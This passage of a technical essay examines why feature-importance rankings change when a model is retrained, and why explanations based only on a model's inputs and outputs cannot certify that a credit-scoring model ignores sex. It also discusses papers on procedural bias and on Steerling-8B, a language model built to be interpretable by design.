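The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to train many models from different random seeds and average their importance scores. If the models are independent, the variance of an average over M of them is 1/M of the variance for one model. To keep the chance of ranking two features in the wrong order below 5%, one needs about

M = 2.7·(σ/Δ)²

models, where Δ is the true gap between the features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between their scores. If the gap is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 standard deviations, the number rises to 120.

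In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which retraining reversed the order of two correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%. This suggests that most of those features were not interchangeable in the training data. If they were, two separate averages would rank them in opposite orders half the time, however many models went into each. Interchangeable features should be reported as tied, which gives up completeness. Since averages almost never tie exactly, identifying a tie requires testing whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

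Averaging over 25 models also changes the question to what a training procedure tends to learn. That is useful to a researcher studying the procedure, but a refused applicant wants to know about the model the lender used, and the average may not describe any of the 25 models. If the lender's model relies mostly on x1, a ranking that puts x1 first is correct for that applicant, even if retraining would have reversed the ranking. Averaging also won't remove suppressors, because every model that estimates salaries well from deposits and transfers has to subtract the transfers.

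### Two programs with the same outputs

Two programs can compute the credit score x1·x2² in different ways. Program A multiplies the numbers and never reads the applicant's sex. Program B reads it first, then computes (x1·x2)·x2 for women and x1·(x2·x2) for men. Both return the same score for every applicant, so they get the same black-box explanations. No such explanation can certify that a program ignored sex, even with unlimited queries.

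Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reach a similar conclusion about what they call procedural bias, where a model reasons differently about different groups solely because of a protected attribute such as sex or race. They argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model is free of it. Programs A and B show that this is true of methods limited to inputs and outputs, but Popoola and Sheppard's proof has two problems.

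One paper defines a model as fair if its explanations have the same distribution among people who share all the relevant features but differ in the protected attribute. The paper then claims that a fair model and an unfair one can receive identical explanations. But this definition depends only on the explanations, so two models that receive the same explanation for every person are either both fair or both unfair. The claim needs a definition of fair reasoning that doesn't depend on the explanation method.

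The other problem is that their proof sketch uses a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. Such a model is a serious practical danger, but its decision function differs from a fair model's, so an auditor could catch it by querying it with real applicants' forms. The argument from programs A and B doesn't depend on which inputs the auditor chooses.

Much of what people mean by unfair reasoning shows up in a model's outputs. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate procedural bias with two approved applicants who differ only in their group, but debt counts more heavily against one of them. If this means that extra debt lowers that applicant's score faster, an auditor can detect it by adding £100 of debt to both applications and comparing how much each score falls.

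Someone who cares only about how a lender treats applicants might therefore see nothing wrong with program B. The difference matters if a rule forbids the lender to consider sex at all. It also matters if engineers change the formula for men and forget the one for women, because program B will then start to discriminate, which can't happen with program A.

### What access to the inside adds

Anyone who can read the source code can see that program B reads the applicant's sex, so the limit applies to black-box explanations. It does not show that post-hoc methods in general are unable to certify fairness, because some of them use a model's weights and internal activity.

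*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods for inspecting a finished network come with no guarantees, because nobody trained the network to make the explanations valid. For example, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can remove the information and see whether the output changes, but this may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the result can be misleading.

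These are difficulties rather than impossibility proofs, and Madsen and colleagues accept that each of the methods could in principle succeed. Their own solution is to build the explanation into training. They work at Guide Labs, which developed the language model they present, Steerling-8B. Just before producing its output, the model represents the text in terms of labelled concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum:

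score = contributions of the concepts + a residual that no concept accounts for.

Steerling-8B was trained to fill in text with some words masked out. Masking a word to measure its effect therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on, which avoids the common objection that deleting features produces unfamiliar inputs. The model scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

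We learn more about the process from the exact sum than we could from black-box queries, because changing a concept's contribution changes the score by a known amount. But the sum covers only the final step. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable, and the large network that computes the concepts remains opaque. The concept labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that might carry hidden information about gender. The sum would still be exact, but an auditor checking whether the model uses gender would miss it.

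They also suggest that a fixed set of concepts helps when equally good models have different explanations. It does give the explanations a common vocabulary. But if two concepts usually occur together, two training runs could still divide credit differently between those concepts, and the theorem about rankings would apply to concepts as it does to features.

Training data and weights are useful for answering different questions. Steerling-8B can retrieve training text that resembles its output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the two are similar, not that the text caused the output. For the salary model, someone with the lender's records could plot transfers against salaries and quickly see that they are unrelated. No inspection of the model's weights would reveal this. The records would not, however, help distinguish program A from program B.
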